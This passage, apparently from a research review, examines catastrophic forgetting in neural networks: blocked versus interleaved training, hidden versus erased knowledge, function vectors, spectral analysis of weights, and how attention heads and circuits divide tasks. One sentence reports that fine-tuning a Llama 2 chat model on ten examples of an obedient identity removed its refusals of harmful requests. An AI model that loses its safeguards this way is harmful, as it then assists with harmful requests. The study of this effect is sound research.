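In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, the journal version of this work, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) argue that a network that solves a task in context retains less of it afterwards because it has stored little in its weights. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how early tasks can also lose influence within a single long prompt, but this comes from how attention weighs the examples.

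Each block in this experiment contained examples from one task, not a whole task family. But the result suggests why switching families is more likely to cause forgetting than switching tasks within a family. A transformer that has learned to fit linear functions makes small errors on a new linear function, so a run of prompts about that function should cause little forgetting. When the first block of quadratic functions arrives, the model's fitting procedure is wrong for nearly every prompt, and the resulting errors cause large updates to the weights that implement that procedure.

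### A cue that blocks never require

Blocked training can fail even when every input includes a cue identifying its task. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, trained a small network with one hidden layer on images of a blurred spot in one of 25 positions, each paired with a task cue. One task depended on the spot's horizontal position and the other on its vertical position.

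With interleaved training, the network reached 100% accuracy on both tasks. About 20% of the hidden units became specific to one task, and the weights from the two cues to the hidden units became anticorrelated, so each cue switched on some units and suppressed others. After blocked training, the network applied the second task's rule to both tasks, and no task-specific units had formed.

The cue never changes within a block, so the network can solve the current task without using it. The absent task's cue is zero throughout the block, so the gradient on its weights is also zero. Only training on a mixture of tasks penalises the network for treating the same image alike under both cues.

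To check that the lack of this division of units had caused the forgetting, Flesch and colleagues set the cue weights by hand so that each hidden unit had a positive weight from one cue and a negative weight from the other. Blocked training then caused no forgetting. In terms of the worked example, the division had removed the overlap. The network could also learn the division during blocked training if an extra step strengthened the links between a cue and the units active with it, although some forgetting returned when the blocks were longer. In *A Neural Network Model of Continual Learning with Cognitive Control*, Russin, Zolfaghar and colleagues (2022) got a similar result with a small network that compared people's popularity and competence. Assigning half of the hidden units to each type of comparison stopped the network from forgetting the first when it learned the second.

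Interleaving works less well when the cue is unclear. Flesch and colleagues blurred the cue by carrying over part of it from previous examples. As the blur increased, the network trained on interleaved tasks moved from two separate rules to a single diagonal boundary, a compromise that gave the right answer where the tasks agreed and often the wrong one where they differed. The researchers introduced the blur to model people, who had done better on a similar task after blocked training than after interleaved training.

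A transformer trained on linear and quadratic functions usually gets no explicit cue about which family a prompt comes from, and training on a block of quadratic functions does not reward it for inferring the family from the prompt.

### Correcting the damage as it occurs

Interleaving also lets training on the old family correct the damage done by training on the new one. At the end of the first block, A's gradient is zero, so more training on A would change nothing. The gradient becomes nonzero only after training on B has disturbed what the model learned from A, and by then a blocked schedule has no more examples of A.

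In the worked example, forgetting shrinks quickly when training returns to A. At 60°, the first block on B leaves an error of 0.25 on A. After another block on A and another on B, the error is 0.0625, because each switch halves the distance to the weights that solve both tasks. Repeated blocks thus approach the same solution as interleaving, and the crucial difference is whether training returns to A at all.

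*The Free-Recipe Limit* covered 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Interleaving two mathematics skills raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points compared with training on them in blocks, and it helped in all six pairs. Forgetting of the first skill accounted for 76% of the gap, so testing only the second skill would have missed most of it.

If two tasks contradict each other, no schedule can satisfy both. At 180° in the worked example, A requires w·a = 1 and B requires w·a = −1. Equal interleaving settles at w·a = 0, with a loss of 0.5 on each task, while blocked training ends with a loss of 2 on A and no loss on B. Chen, Chen and colleagues derived the same prediction for a linear model, in which interleaving gives a compromise weighted by the number of examples and blocked training fits the last task fully.

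To test this, they split each set of mathematics problems in two and wrote the answers to each half in a different, equally correct format. Training on the halves in blocks rather than interleaving them hardly affected how many problems the models could solve. But it changed the share of answers in one of the formats by 27 percentage points in one set of problems and 44 in another, compared with 0.5 points when both halves used the same format. The effect disappeared when the training inputs stated which format to use, because the two halves no longer had different target answers for the same input.

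## Is a forgotten family erased or only hidden?

When blocked training ruins a model's performance on its first task family, the weights may have lost the old computation, or they may still contain it but the usual prompt no longer triggers it. A model that has lost the computation must learn the family again, but a different prompt, a few training steps or a small edit to the weights might restore performance if the computation is only hidden.

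### Changed prompts and brief retraining

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from its prompt. They first tested this on in-context linear regression. They pretrained a model on problems whose weight vectors came either from a fixed set or from a continuous distribution, then fine-tuned it using only the fixed set. The fine-tuned model did worse than before on linear functions outside the set.

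Researchers made a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data by multiplying all its outputs by a constant, then divided the model's answer by the same constant. If f(x) = w·x and the constant is 3, the prompt describes the function 3w·x, which is still linear but unlikely to be in the fixed set of functions used for fine-tuning. This recovered some of the lost accuracy without changing any weights, so the model must still have contained a more general fitting procedure. Translating the prompt into another language had a similar effect in language models, whose fine-tuning data is mostly English.

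Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage.

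Researchers tested whether the old facts had survived by taking the model at many points in training, retraining it briefly on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. Nobody's birthday can be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The retrained model scored nearly 100% when taken 150 steps into training on the new people, and 96% when taken at the end of that training.

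This test would not work for a family such as linear functions. Retraining on half of the linear functions teaches a procedure that also fits the other half, so a good score could reflect new learning. The same problem affects another of Zheng and colleagues' examples. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. But refusing is a general behaviour, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that never had it.

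The early steps on the new questions changed the weights along much the same directions as training on the old questions had, which suggests that they partly reversed that earlier training. Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the bottom layers. Freezing these layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

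In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied procedures instead of facts. They took transformers that could count how often one letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. The models often kept the old computation and added a small transformation on top, which the researchers call a wrapper. For example, if the new letter always occurred three more times than the old one in the fine-tuning data, a model could count the old letter and add three. Pruning a few weights or neurons restored the old behaviour.

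Both of these tasks involve counting, so the new one could reuse the old computation. The fine-tuning also used a low learning rate. Training on a long block of quadratic functions at the full learning rate might do much more damage to a procedure for fitting linear functions.

### Facts that return without help

In all these experiments, the old ability returned only after someone changed the prompt, the training data or the weights. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, by contrast, describes forgetting that partly reverses while the model keeps training only on new facts.

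The researchers pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For every attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they split the possible answers at random into two halves. Group A's answers came from one half and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A went through three phases:

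- Collapse: recall fell quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- Recovery: recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
- Erosion: recall then declined slowly and did not return.

Recall of group B stayed mostly intact. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

To explain this, the researchers built a small associative memory, a network that maps keys to answers. A key stands for the subject of a fact, and fact i has the key

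k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i,

where μ is a unit vector common to all keys, e_i is a random unit vector specific to the fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Keys overlap in the transformer too, because the same sentence templates state everyone's employer or birthplace.

The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h_i, rescales this state to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂ to get a score for every possible answer. The rescaling, called normalization, is also standard in transformers.

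Training on a new fact changes W₁ along that fact's key, so it also moves the hidden state of every old fact with an overlapping key. The random parts of two keys are almost at right angles, so any two keys have an inner product of about α. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore moves according to

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together.

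This common shift is large only if the model's errors on the new facts have something in common. At first they do, because the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers while every correct answer is in B's half. The shift therefore raises the scores of the answers in B's half, even on questions about group A.

Suppose the correct answer to an old question is Paris, which scores 6. Rome, in the same half of the answers, scores 4, and Lima, in the other half, scores 2. If the shift adds 5 to every answer in Lima's half, Lima scores 7 and the model wrongly answers Lima, even though it still ranks Paris above Rome. In the associative memory, when accuracy on A was lowest, the right answer still ranked first within its half for most of A's facts.

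### How normalization reverses the shift

Let s be the length of the common shift and σ the length of the part of a hidden state specific to one fact, with the two at right angles. After normalization, the length of the specific part is σ/√(s² + σ²) times the total length. If σ is 1 and s grows from 0 to 3, this ratio falls from 1 to 0.32.

Early in fine-tuning, shrinking the specific parts reduces the loss on the new facts, because those parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new answers, the specific parts point to the right ones, and the shift makes them too weak. Gradient descent then reduces the shift. The researchers derived the approximate rate of change

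ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where d is the number of dimensions. The quantity γ_sh measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts. Once the predictions have moved into B's half, γ_sh is close to zero, because a common shift cannot pick out one answer within that half. From then on, s grows while γ_ind is negative and shrinks once it is positive.

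Without normalization, the rate is simply αγ_sh. The shift stops growing but nothing reverses it, and in the experiments the old facts never returned.

The shift develops quickly because all the new facts contribute to it. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, as in the simulations, the errors' common component affects every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, while a fact's own error affects its state with a weight of only 1/128. The collapse comes first because the model learns individual answers slowly. The changes specific to each old fact are also small at first, but they keep accumulating after the shift retreats and cause the erosion.

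### Removing the shift

To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much the trained transformer's answer scores had changed since the start of fine-tuning, averaged the change over all of A's facts about the same attribute, and subtracted this average shift from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow erosion remained. The correction is the same for everyone's employer, so it cannot supply any particular person's employer, and the model must still have stored that information.

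They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts it already knew. One set of new facts assigned random employers, cities, countries and languages to invented people, and another gave the manufacturers of real products. The answers in both sets began differently from those of the old facts. Recall of the old facts dropped with both sets but recovered only when the new facts were about invented people.

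The proposed explanation is that the type of product, unlike an invented name, gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction kept helping with the new facts and training never removed the shift. This explanation is less certain than the one for the small transformer because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

Averaging scores is harder in a pretrained model because its old facts come with many different prompts, so the researchers edited the weights instead. They used singular value decomposition to split the total change to each weight matrix in the transformer's layers into a sum of simple components, each linking one input direction to one output direction. They then removed the largest component from each change. This largely eliminated the collapse for both sets of new facts, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

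This result is informative because the researchers removed so little of the update, since removing all of it would restore the old model by definition. The edit also made the model worse at the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests that a shift towards one part of the answer range may explain the sudden collapse that Zheng and colleagues found. But they drew the attributes of old and new people from the same pools, and in the newer experiments, new answers from the full range caused only gradual forgetting. Such a shift therefore does not easily explain the collapse.

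Simple corrections to the outputs also restore little in many released language models. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 pairs of models before and after further training that had made them worse at predicting web text. Applying a fixed bonus or penalty to each of 4,096 common tokens reversed less than 10% of this decline. Also making a single adjustment to the model's confidence reversed as much as 36%, but only about 1% for models trained further on mathematics, which had declined the most.

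Yang used one correction for all text, which is much cruder than a separate correction for each attribute, so the models may have kept more than these figures suggest. Recovery also does not necessarily mean that a fixed change in bias or confidence caused the loss. In a simulation that damaged a small model's output weights at random, without any such change, the same kind of correction still recovered 29% of the loss.

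### From facts to families

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* studies sets of facts, not task families. Groups A and B both require the model to look up an answer, and differ only in the people they cover and the answers they use. No experiment switches from one kind of computation to another.

Parts of the mechanism should still apply to linear and quadratic functions. Transformers use normalization on every task, and prompts from the two families look alike, so training on one family will change the internal states that the other produces. The errors during a block of quadratic functions also have something in common, because nearly every prompt requires the model to use squared inputs.

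The spontaneous recovery is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the shared direction becoming useless for the new material, as it did with the invented people. A change that makes the model treat prompts as quadratic stays useful throughout a quadratic block, much as the type of product stayed useful for predicting the manufacturer. Linear functions might then stay hidden until a different prompt or more training brought them back.

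Facts can fade one at a time, but the whole family of linear functions may erode together, because they all depend on the same fitting procedure. Damage to that procedure might also be easier to repair, since a few examples of any linear functions would help with all of them.

### Losing the link between prompt and task

Kotha and colleagues proposed that a model may keep a family's procedure but fail to infer when to use it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure inside language models in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. A function vector is a kind of task vector, an internal activation that encodes which task the model has inferred from its prompt.

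To find a function vector, they gave a model prompts with shuffled example answers, so the examples no longer defined the task. They then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the ten heads that raised this probability most.

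Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on sequences of language tasks and tracked their performance on other tests. When performance on a test fell, the test's function vector had usually moved away from its original direction, and it tended to move back when performance recovered. A task tended to cause more forgetting on a test when their function vectors were less similar, which adds to the mixed evidence on how task similarity affects forgetting.

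They then changed the function vectors directly. Adding the original function vector to a fine-tuned model's activations raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, by an average of 7.3 points in one sequence of tasks. Subtracting the function vector of the newly trained task raised one fine-tuned model's HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The recovery was partial, since all four original models scored above 57.

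The vector was the same for every question, so it could not have contained the answers. The fine-tuned model must have been able to work out some answers it was no longer giving. But a vector might improve scores superficially, for example by restoring the expected answer format. The researchers also tried five layers and reported the best result, which can exaggerate the benefit.

They describe a model's prediction as

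P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ,

where x is the prompt, y the answer and θ the inferred task. In their view, forgetting comes mainly from changes in P(θ | x), the inference of the task, while P(y | x, θ), the ability to do it, survives.

After some fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt made a model perform worse. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 58 to 47 without examples and from 59 to 24 with five examples. A transformer that fits linear or quadratic functions relies entirely on the examples in its prompt, so damage to the way it uses them could make it fail on a task family even if the fitting procedure survived.

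### Old tasks in the weight matrices

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined the weights directly. They trained three kinds of network, each on four tasks in sequence. A multi-layer perceptron learned robot manipulation skills, an image network learned different sets of CIFAR-100 classes, and GPT-2, a small transformer, learned to predict English, mathematical text, code and German.

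They split each weight matrix by singular value decomposition, as in the OLMo experiment:

W = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Each term is a mode, with input direction v_k, output direction u_k and strength σ_k, its singular value. In a large random matrix, the singular values fall in a predictable range. If the matrix is m by n and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the range is roughly

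τ|√m − √n| to τ(√m + √n).

For a 400 by 100 matrix with τ = 0.05, the range is 0.5 to 1.5. Modes inside the range form the bulk, and those outside it form the spectral edge. Nearly all modes are in the bulk before training, which pushes some of them out, so the edge is a natural place to look for what a network has learned. Kallel and colleagues estimated the range separately for each matrix.

After each task, they took the change ΔW that the task had made to a matrix and undid the part that involved the edge. The part they kept was

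(I − P_U) ΔW (I − P_V),

where P_U and P_V project onto the output and input directions of the edge modes. With four tasks in sequence, there are six combinations of a later training block and an earlier task, and hence 18 across the three networks. Undoing the edge changes lowered the loss on the earlier task in 16 of the 18. Undoing changes that involved an equal number of random bulk modes restored far less.

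The edit that recovered the earlier tasks also damaged the task the network had just learned. Changes involving the edge are also typically larger, which alone could explain why undoing them had more effect. But when Kallel and colleagues rescaled the two removals to the same size, removing edge changes still generally left lower losses on the earlier tasks.

The edge's directions mostly persisted through later training. In one example layer per network, the upper edge's directions overlapped geometrically by 77% to 89% from one task to the next, compared with at most 20% by chance. After all four tasks, the edge in the image and robot networks still contained 97% of the modes that had entered it during the first task. In GPT-2, it still contained 81%.

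A network can lose an ability even if the directions it used survive. Suppose one mode links v₁ to u₁ and another links v₂ to u₂. If training linked v₁ to u₂ and v₂ to u₁ instead, the two modes would still cover the same input and output directions, but the matrix would compute something different. The networks' modes did not change this drastically, but later tasks altered the connections between edge inputs and edge outputs more, per matrix entry, than any other part of the matrix.

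Later tasks have this effect because they use many of the same directions. In the example layers, the second task's inputs aligned with the upper edge 6.3 to 7.3 times as strongly as with the bulk, even before training on that task began. According to the curvature formula, the resulting changes would be especially harmful if the old loss is steep in these directions.

To test whether changes to the edge cause forgetting, Kallel and colleagues blocked those changes. Before each new task, they added the current edge directions to a protected set and removed the part of every update that involved this set. They measured forgetting as the share of what the network had gained in learning a task that it later lost. In the image network, edge protection reduced average forgetting of the first three tasks from 54% to 28%, while protecting an equal number of random bulk modes reduced it only to 51%.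 Edge protection cut forgetting by about a third in the robot network but only by about a tenth in GPT-2. It did little harm to the new tasks in all three networks.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on four classification tasks. Protecting the edge meant that the model's loss on web text rose by 0.24 instead of 0.31, but it did not reduce forgetting among the classification tasks. Because protection prevents damage, we cannot use these experiments to learn whether an ability that has already disappeared is still stored. The experiments that undo earlier changes are better evidence for that.

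### Information that a probe can read

Many studies look for surviving knowledge by training a linear probe to read the old task's labels from the frozen network's activations. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) reports that replaying a few old examples during later training was enough to keep old classes distinguishable to a probe, but keeping them distinguishable in the network's own outputs took many more. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), linearly realigning an image network's activations restored most, but not all, of a probe's accuracy on the old task.

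These results show that the old classes are still decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to tell them apart, but not that the network can still use this information. The probe learns from the correct old labels and may perform part of the computation that the network used to perform. For instance, even if a probe can read the weight vector w from a transformer's activations after a quadratic block, the transformer may have lost the steps that turn w into a prediction.

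*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of deliberate forgetting, reports an extreme case in which what survived could hardly be called an intact skill. After one method was used to remove a class from an image network, the network correctly labelled none of that class's images and only 28% of the rest. A probe still identified 54% of the images from the removed class, but only 24% of the others.

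Changing the prompt is a stronger test because it leaves the weights unchanged and requires no new classifier. Undoing a small part of an update is also informative if a random edit of the same size does not help. Retraining on unrelated data can be useful too, because that data cannot teach the old task. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) describes deliberately erased concepts that returned after such retraining.

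### Relearning with a proper control

Relearning speed can test whether a model still stores a forgotten task, even when the old data would teach the task from scratch. The test has to compare the model with one that never learned the task but is otherwise as similar as possible.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, made this comparison for invented facts in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. One version of the model learned, for example, that Myrorak's element is zoridium. A control version trained on both words as many times as the first, but never in the same statement, and a third learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on the same series of new facts before retraining on the correct fact.

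The version that had once learned a fact relearned it with about 0.7 fewer updates than the control, a saving of about 18% of the roughly four updates that a new fact required. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable saving, so practice with the question does not appear to explain the result. The model still slightly favoured the correct answers before retraining, but the saving remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

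Zhou's 18% saving measures how quickly the model relearned the fact itself, so it does not mean that 18% of the fact survived. It also does not contradict the 96% that Zheng and colleagues found, because they retrained on other questions and counted the old facts that became available again.

A language resembles a task family more than a set of facts does, because recognising it requires a procedure that works on new sentences. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. After 4,000 steps of French, a model that had first learned German predicted German word fragments with only 25.9% accuracy, even with its original German output stage reattached. That output stage scored 25.4% on shuffled inputs, so the model's processing of the audio no longer contributed anything useful.

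When training returned to German, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French. Simply having learned another language before French therefore could not explain most of the advantage. Comparing the models' internal representations had not clearly separated the effect of earlier German training from that of earlier English training, so relearning tests can be more informative.

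Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the models that had once learned German and those that had learned only French. The relearning advantage shrank most when they swapped the first four layers, which process basic features of sound. The later layers, where the models represent speech sounds and words, contributed less. Some of what the models learned from German had survived, mainly in the early processing that French could also use, but they still needed most of the usual training to recover their German.

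The same design could test whether training on quadratic functions erases a model's ability to fit linear ones. One model would train on linear functions and then quadratic ones, a control would train only on quadratic functions, and both would then train on linear functions. If the first model learned the linear functions faster than the control, it would have kept something useful from its first block. If a changed prompt also restored its accuracy before any retraining, the procedure for fitting linear functions must have survived.

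## Do families get their own attention heads and circuits?

Training on quadratic functions would do little damage to a procedure for fitting linear ones if the two families used different components. Attention heads are candidates because a transformer has many of them and they work in parallel. Researchers have proved that training a very small model can give each task its own head. The evidence from language models is mixed and depends heavily on which components researchers examine and how they find them.

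### One head per task

In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) analysed a transformer reduced to a single attention layer. Each prompt contains L examples and a query. Each input is a list of d random numbers, each output is a list of I numbers, and each task is to predict one number in the output. The first output number might depend linearly on input numbers 1 to 10, the second on input numbers 11 to 20, and so on, with no overlap. The linear functions change from prompt to prompt, but each task always uses the same positions in the input list.

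Each head compares each example's inputs with the query to get attention weights, then uses those weights to average the examples' outputs. For task i, the head's ω_i sets how much that task's inputs count in the comparison, and its μ_i sets how much the head contributes to that task's prediction.

Training goes through three phases:

- Warm-up: the loss falls slowly while the heads compete for each task.
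- Emergence: one head's weights for the task grow rapidly, and the loss suddenly drops.
- Convergence: that head's weights settle at fixed values, and the other heads contribute almost nothing to the task.

The competition works by reinforcement. If stars mark the head that starts with the largest μ_i, its lead over any other head during the warm-up grows roughly according to

d/dt log(ω_i\*/ω_i) ∝ μ_i\* − μ_i

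d/dt log(μ_i\*/μ_i) ∝ ω_i\* − ω_i.

A head with a lead in μ gains a lead in ω, which then increases its lead in μ. The heads also interfere with one another, because each adjusts to an error that depends on the others' predictions. This interference slows all the heads about equally early in training, so it doesn't change which head ends up ahead.

The starting weights therefore determine which head handles which task. The proof requires at least as many heads as tasks, one head with a clear lead on each task, and small positive starting weights already aligned with the division into tasks. An ordinary transformer starts from random weights without this alignment.

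A single head does worse because it has only one set of attention weights for all the tasks. Chen and colleagues describe this as a limited attention budget, B, the sum of ω² over all the inputs. A larger B makes the comparison sharper but concentrates attention on fewer examples, which makes the average noisier. This noise penalty grows as e^B, and the best B is 1 whether the head handles one task or several equal ones. A head with I equal tasks therefore has only 1/I of the budget for each, while a head with one task has all of it.

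For I equal tasks, the best losses are approximately

one head: λ / (1 + L/(edφ))

I heads: λ / (1 + IL/(edφ)),

where λ is the loss of a model that always predicts zero and φ is 1 without noise and larger with it. With three tasks, no noise and 100 times as many examples as inputs, one head has a loss of 2.6% of λ and three heads have a loss of 0.9%. As the prompts get longer, the ratio approaches the number of heads. The single head is a compromise solution, since it performs worse on every task than a head devoted to that task would.

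### Two tasks with overlapping inputs

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained similar one-layer models without the special starting weights. They first studied a single task and found that heads work in pairs. A positive head gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query. A negative head gives more weight to examples whose inputs point the opposite way, and the model subtracts its average. For a small score s, e^s is about 1 + s and e^(−s) is about 1 − s, so the subtraction cancels the constant part and leaves

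prediction ≈ (1/L) Σ y_l (x_l − x̄)·x_query,

where x̄ is the average input. This is what one step of gradient descent on the examples would predict, starting from zero weights and with the average input subtracted.

They then used two tasks with six inputs, 40 examples per prompt and a little noise. The first output depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. Each shared input had the same weight in both tasks, so a model could have used one task's outputs to help predict the other's. The trained models instead predicted each output only from earlier values of the same output.

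With one head, the model used the same comparison for both tasks, with a strength of about 0.5 for inputs 3 and 4 and about 0.42 for the other four. With two heads, it formed one positive and negative pair, with strengths of about 0.13 and 0.12, and used it for both tasks.

Both models were compromises. Their predictions of the first output depended on inputs 5 and 6, which are irrelevant to it. The effect of these inputs would average out over a very long prompt, but in 40 examples they correlate slightly with the first output by chance, and the models' predictions use this correlation as if it were real.

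With four heads, the tasks separated completely. Heads 1 and 2 ignored inputs 5 and 6 and contributed nothing to the second output, while heads 3 and 4 ignored inputs 1 and 2 and contributed nothing to the first. Disabling either pair would therefore not affect the other pair's task.

Three heads are too few to form two separate pairs, but the three-head model still learned approximately the same predictor as the four-head model through superposition, with every head contributing to both tasks. Head 1 was negative and head 2 positive for both tasks, while head 3 was negative for the first task and positive for the second. The following simplified weights show how this can work.

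| Head | Strength on inputs 1–2 | Strength on inputs 3–4 | Strength on inputs 5–6 | Contribution to task 1 | Contribution to task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

The effect of a group of inputs on a task is the sum, over all heads, of each head's strength on those inputs times its contribution to the task. For inputs 1–2 and task 1, the sum is 0 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. For inputs 5–6 and task 1, it is 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0. Each task depends on its own inputs at full strength and not on the others. He and colleagues checked that the weights of their trained model approximately satisfied the same equations.

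Removing head 3 from the simplified model harms both tasks equally. Task 1's use of inputs 1–2 falls from 1 to 2/3, and its use of inputs 5–6, which should be zero, rises to 1/3. Task 2 changes in the same way, with the two pairs of inputs swapped. An ablation would correctly show that the tasks depend on the same head, but it could wrongly suggest that they interfere with each other in the intact model.

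The three-head pattern varied between runs, and He and colleagues describe the weights from only one run in detail. They expect superposition whenever a model has more than two heads but fewer than two per task, though they tested only the three-head case.

In Chen and colleagues' theorem, each task gets one head, whereas in the other paper's four-head model, each task got two. This is probably because the theorem assumes positive starting weights, which seem to prevent negative heads from forming. How heads are allocated therefore depends on how training starts as well as on the tasks.

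### Predicting every task at once

In both studies, the model predicts all the outputs from the same prompt, so it never has to choose a task. The first output always has its own place in the answer, and a head that computes it is always useful.

A prompt from a mixture of linear and quadratic functions has only one correct answer. If a model had one group of heads for each family, both groups would produce predictions for every prompt, so the model would also need to suppress the wrong one. The theorem shows that gradient descent can divide simultaneous tasks among heads, but not that it would divide families the same way when only one applies to each prompt. The number-sequence models learned ten rules with tags but only two without them, which suggests that choosing between tasks can be much harder than performing them.

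The need to choose between families could also make it easier for them to share heads. If only one family is relevant to a prompt, the same head could fit linear functions in one prompt and quadratic functions in the next, without having to fit both at once.

### Circuits for two tasks

This choice does arise in language models, because a typical test prompt contains only one task. To see whether different tasks use different parts of the model, researchers look for each task's circuit, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on that task. They commonly estimate how much the answer depends on each connection between components, keep the few percent with the highest scores, and replace the values passing through the rest with values from a prompt that has a different answer.

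If m is the margin by which a model prefers the right answer to the alternative, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty).

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's margin, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for addition and entity binding in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. An entity-binding prompt might say that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections.

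| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, which suggests that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. Of the third circuit's connections, 15% are also in the addition circuit alone, 55% in the entity-binding circuit alone, 28% in both of the other circuits and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues conclude that the search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit. Seen without the other two, the third circuit might have suggested that one mechanism serves both tasks. Other pairs of tasks and other models gave similar results.

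However, the mixed circuit was just as faithful on addition with only 43% of the addition circuit's connections (28% plus 15%). The other 57% were therefore unnecessary, at least when entity-binding connections replaced them. So a connection's presence in only one circuit is weak evidence that it does something specific to that task.

Circuits can also fail to transfer between versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

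If a circuit for linear functions fails on quadratic ones, it might also fail on other linear functions, such as those with larger weights. Researchers should check for this variation within a family before concluding that the two families use separate circuits.

### How much overlap is a lot?

Some studies compare the circuits' components instead of running one task through another task's circuit. They usually measure overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

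The raw overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret because some components will coincide by chance. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared circuits that each contained 5% of a model's parameters. Two random circuits of this size would share 5% of their parameters. The measured overlap was 13% to 18%, well above chance, but most of each circuit was not shared.

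Overlap also predicts transfer poorly, since two tasks can use the same component in different ways. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which describes circuits for editing strings of symbols, the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, more than most other pairs. Yet they worked less well on each other's tasks than other circuits did.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the circuit for naming the category something belongs to also worked for matching countries with their capitals, but the capital circuits did not work for categories. The category circuit was much larger, so it may have worked on both tasks simply because it included more of the model. Testing only one direction could therefore have suggested either that circuits transfer between the tasks or that they don't, depending on the direction chosen.

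How many heads two tasks share can also depend on the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in the GPT-2 family. One was indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other was naming the colour of an object described in the prompt. The tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large but none in the larger GPT-2 XL. This comparison was preliminary and doesn't show that larger models generally separate tasks more.

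How separate tasks look also depends on the cutoff for including a head. According to *K-MSHC* (2025), the strongest heads for different grammar and arithmetic tasks in a Gemma model hardly overlapped, but weaker heads overlapped more, so a strict cutoff would make the tasks look more separate than a looser one would.

### Removing a task's own circuit

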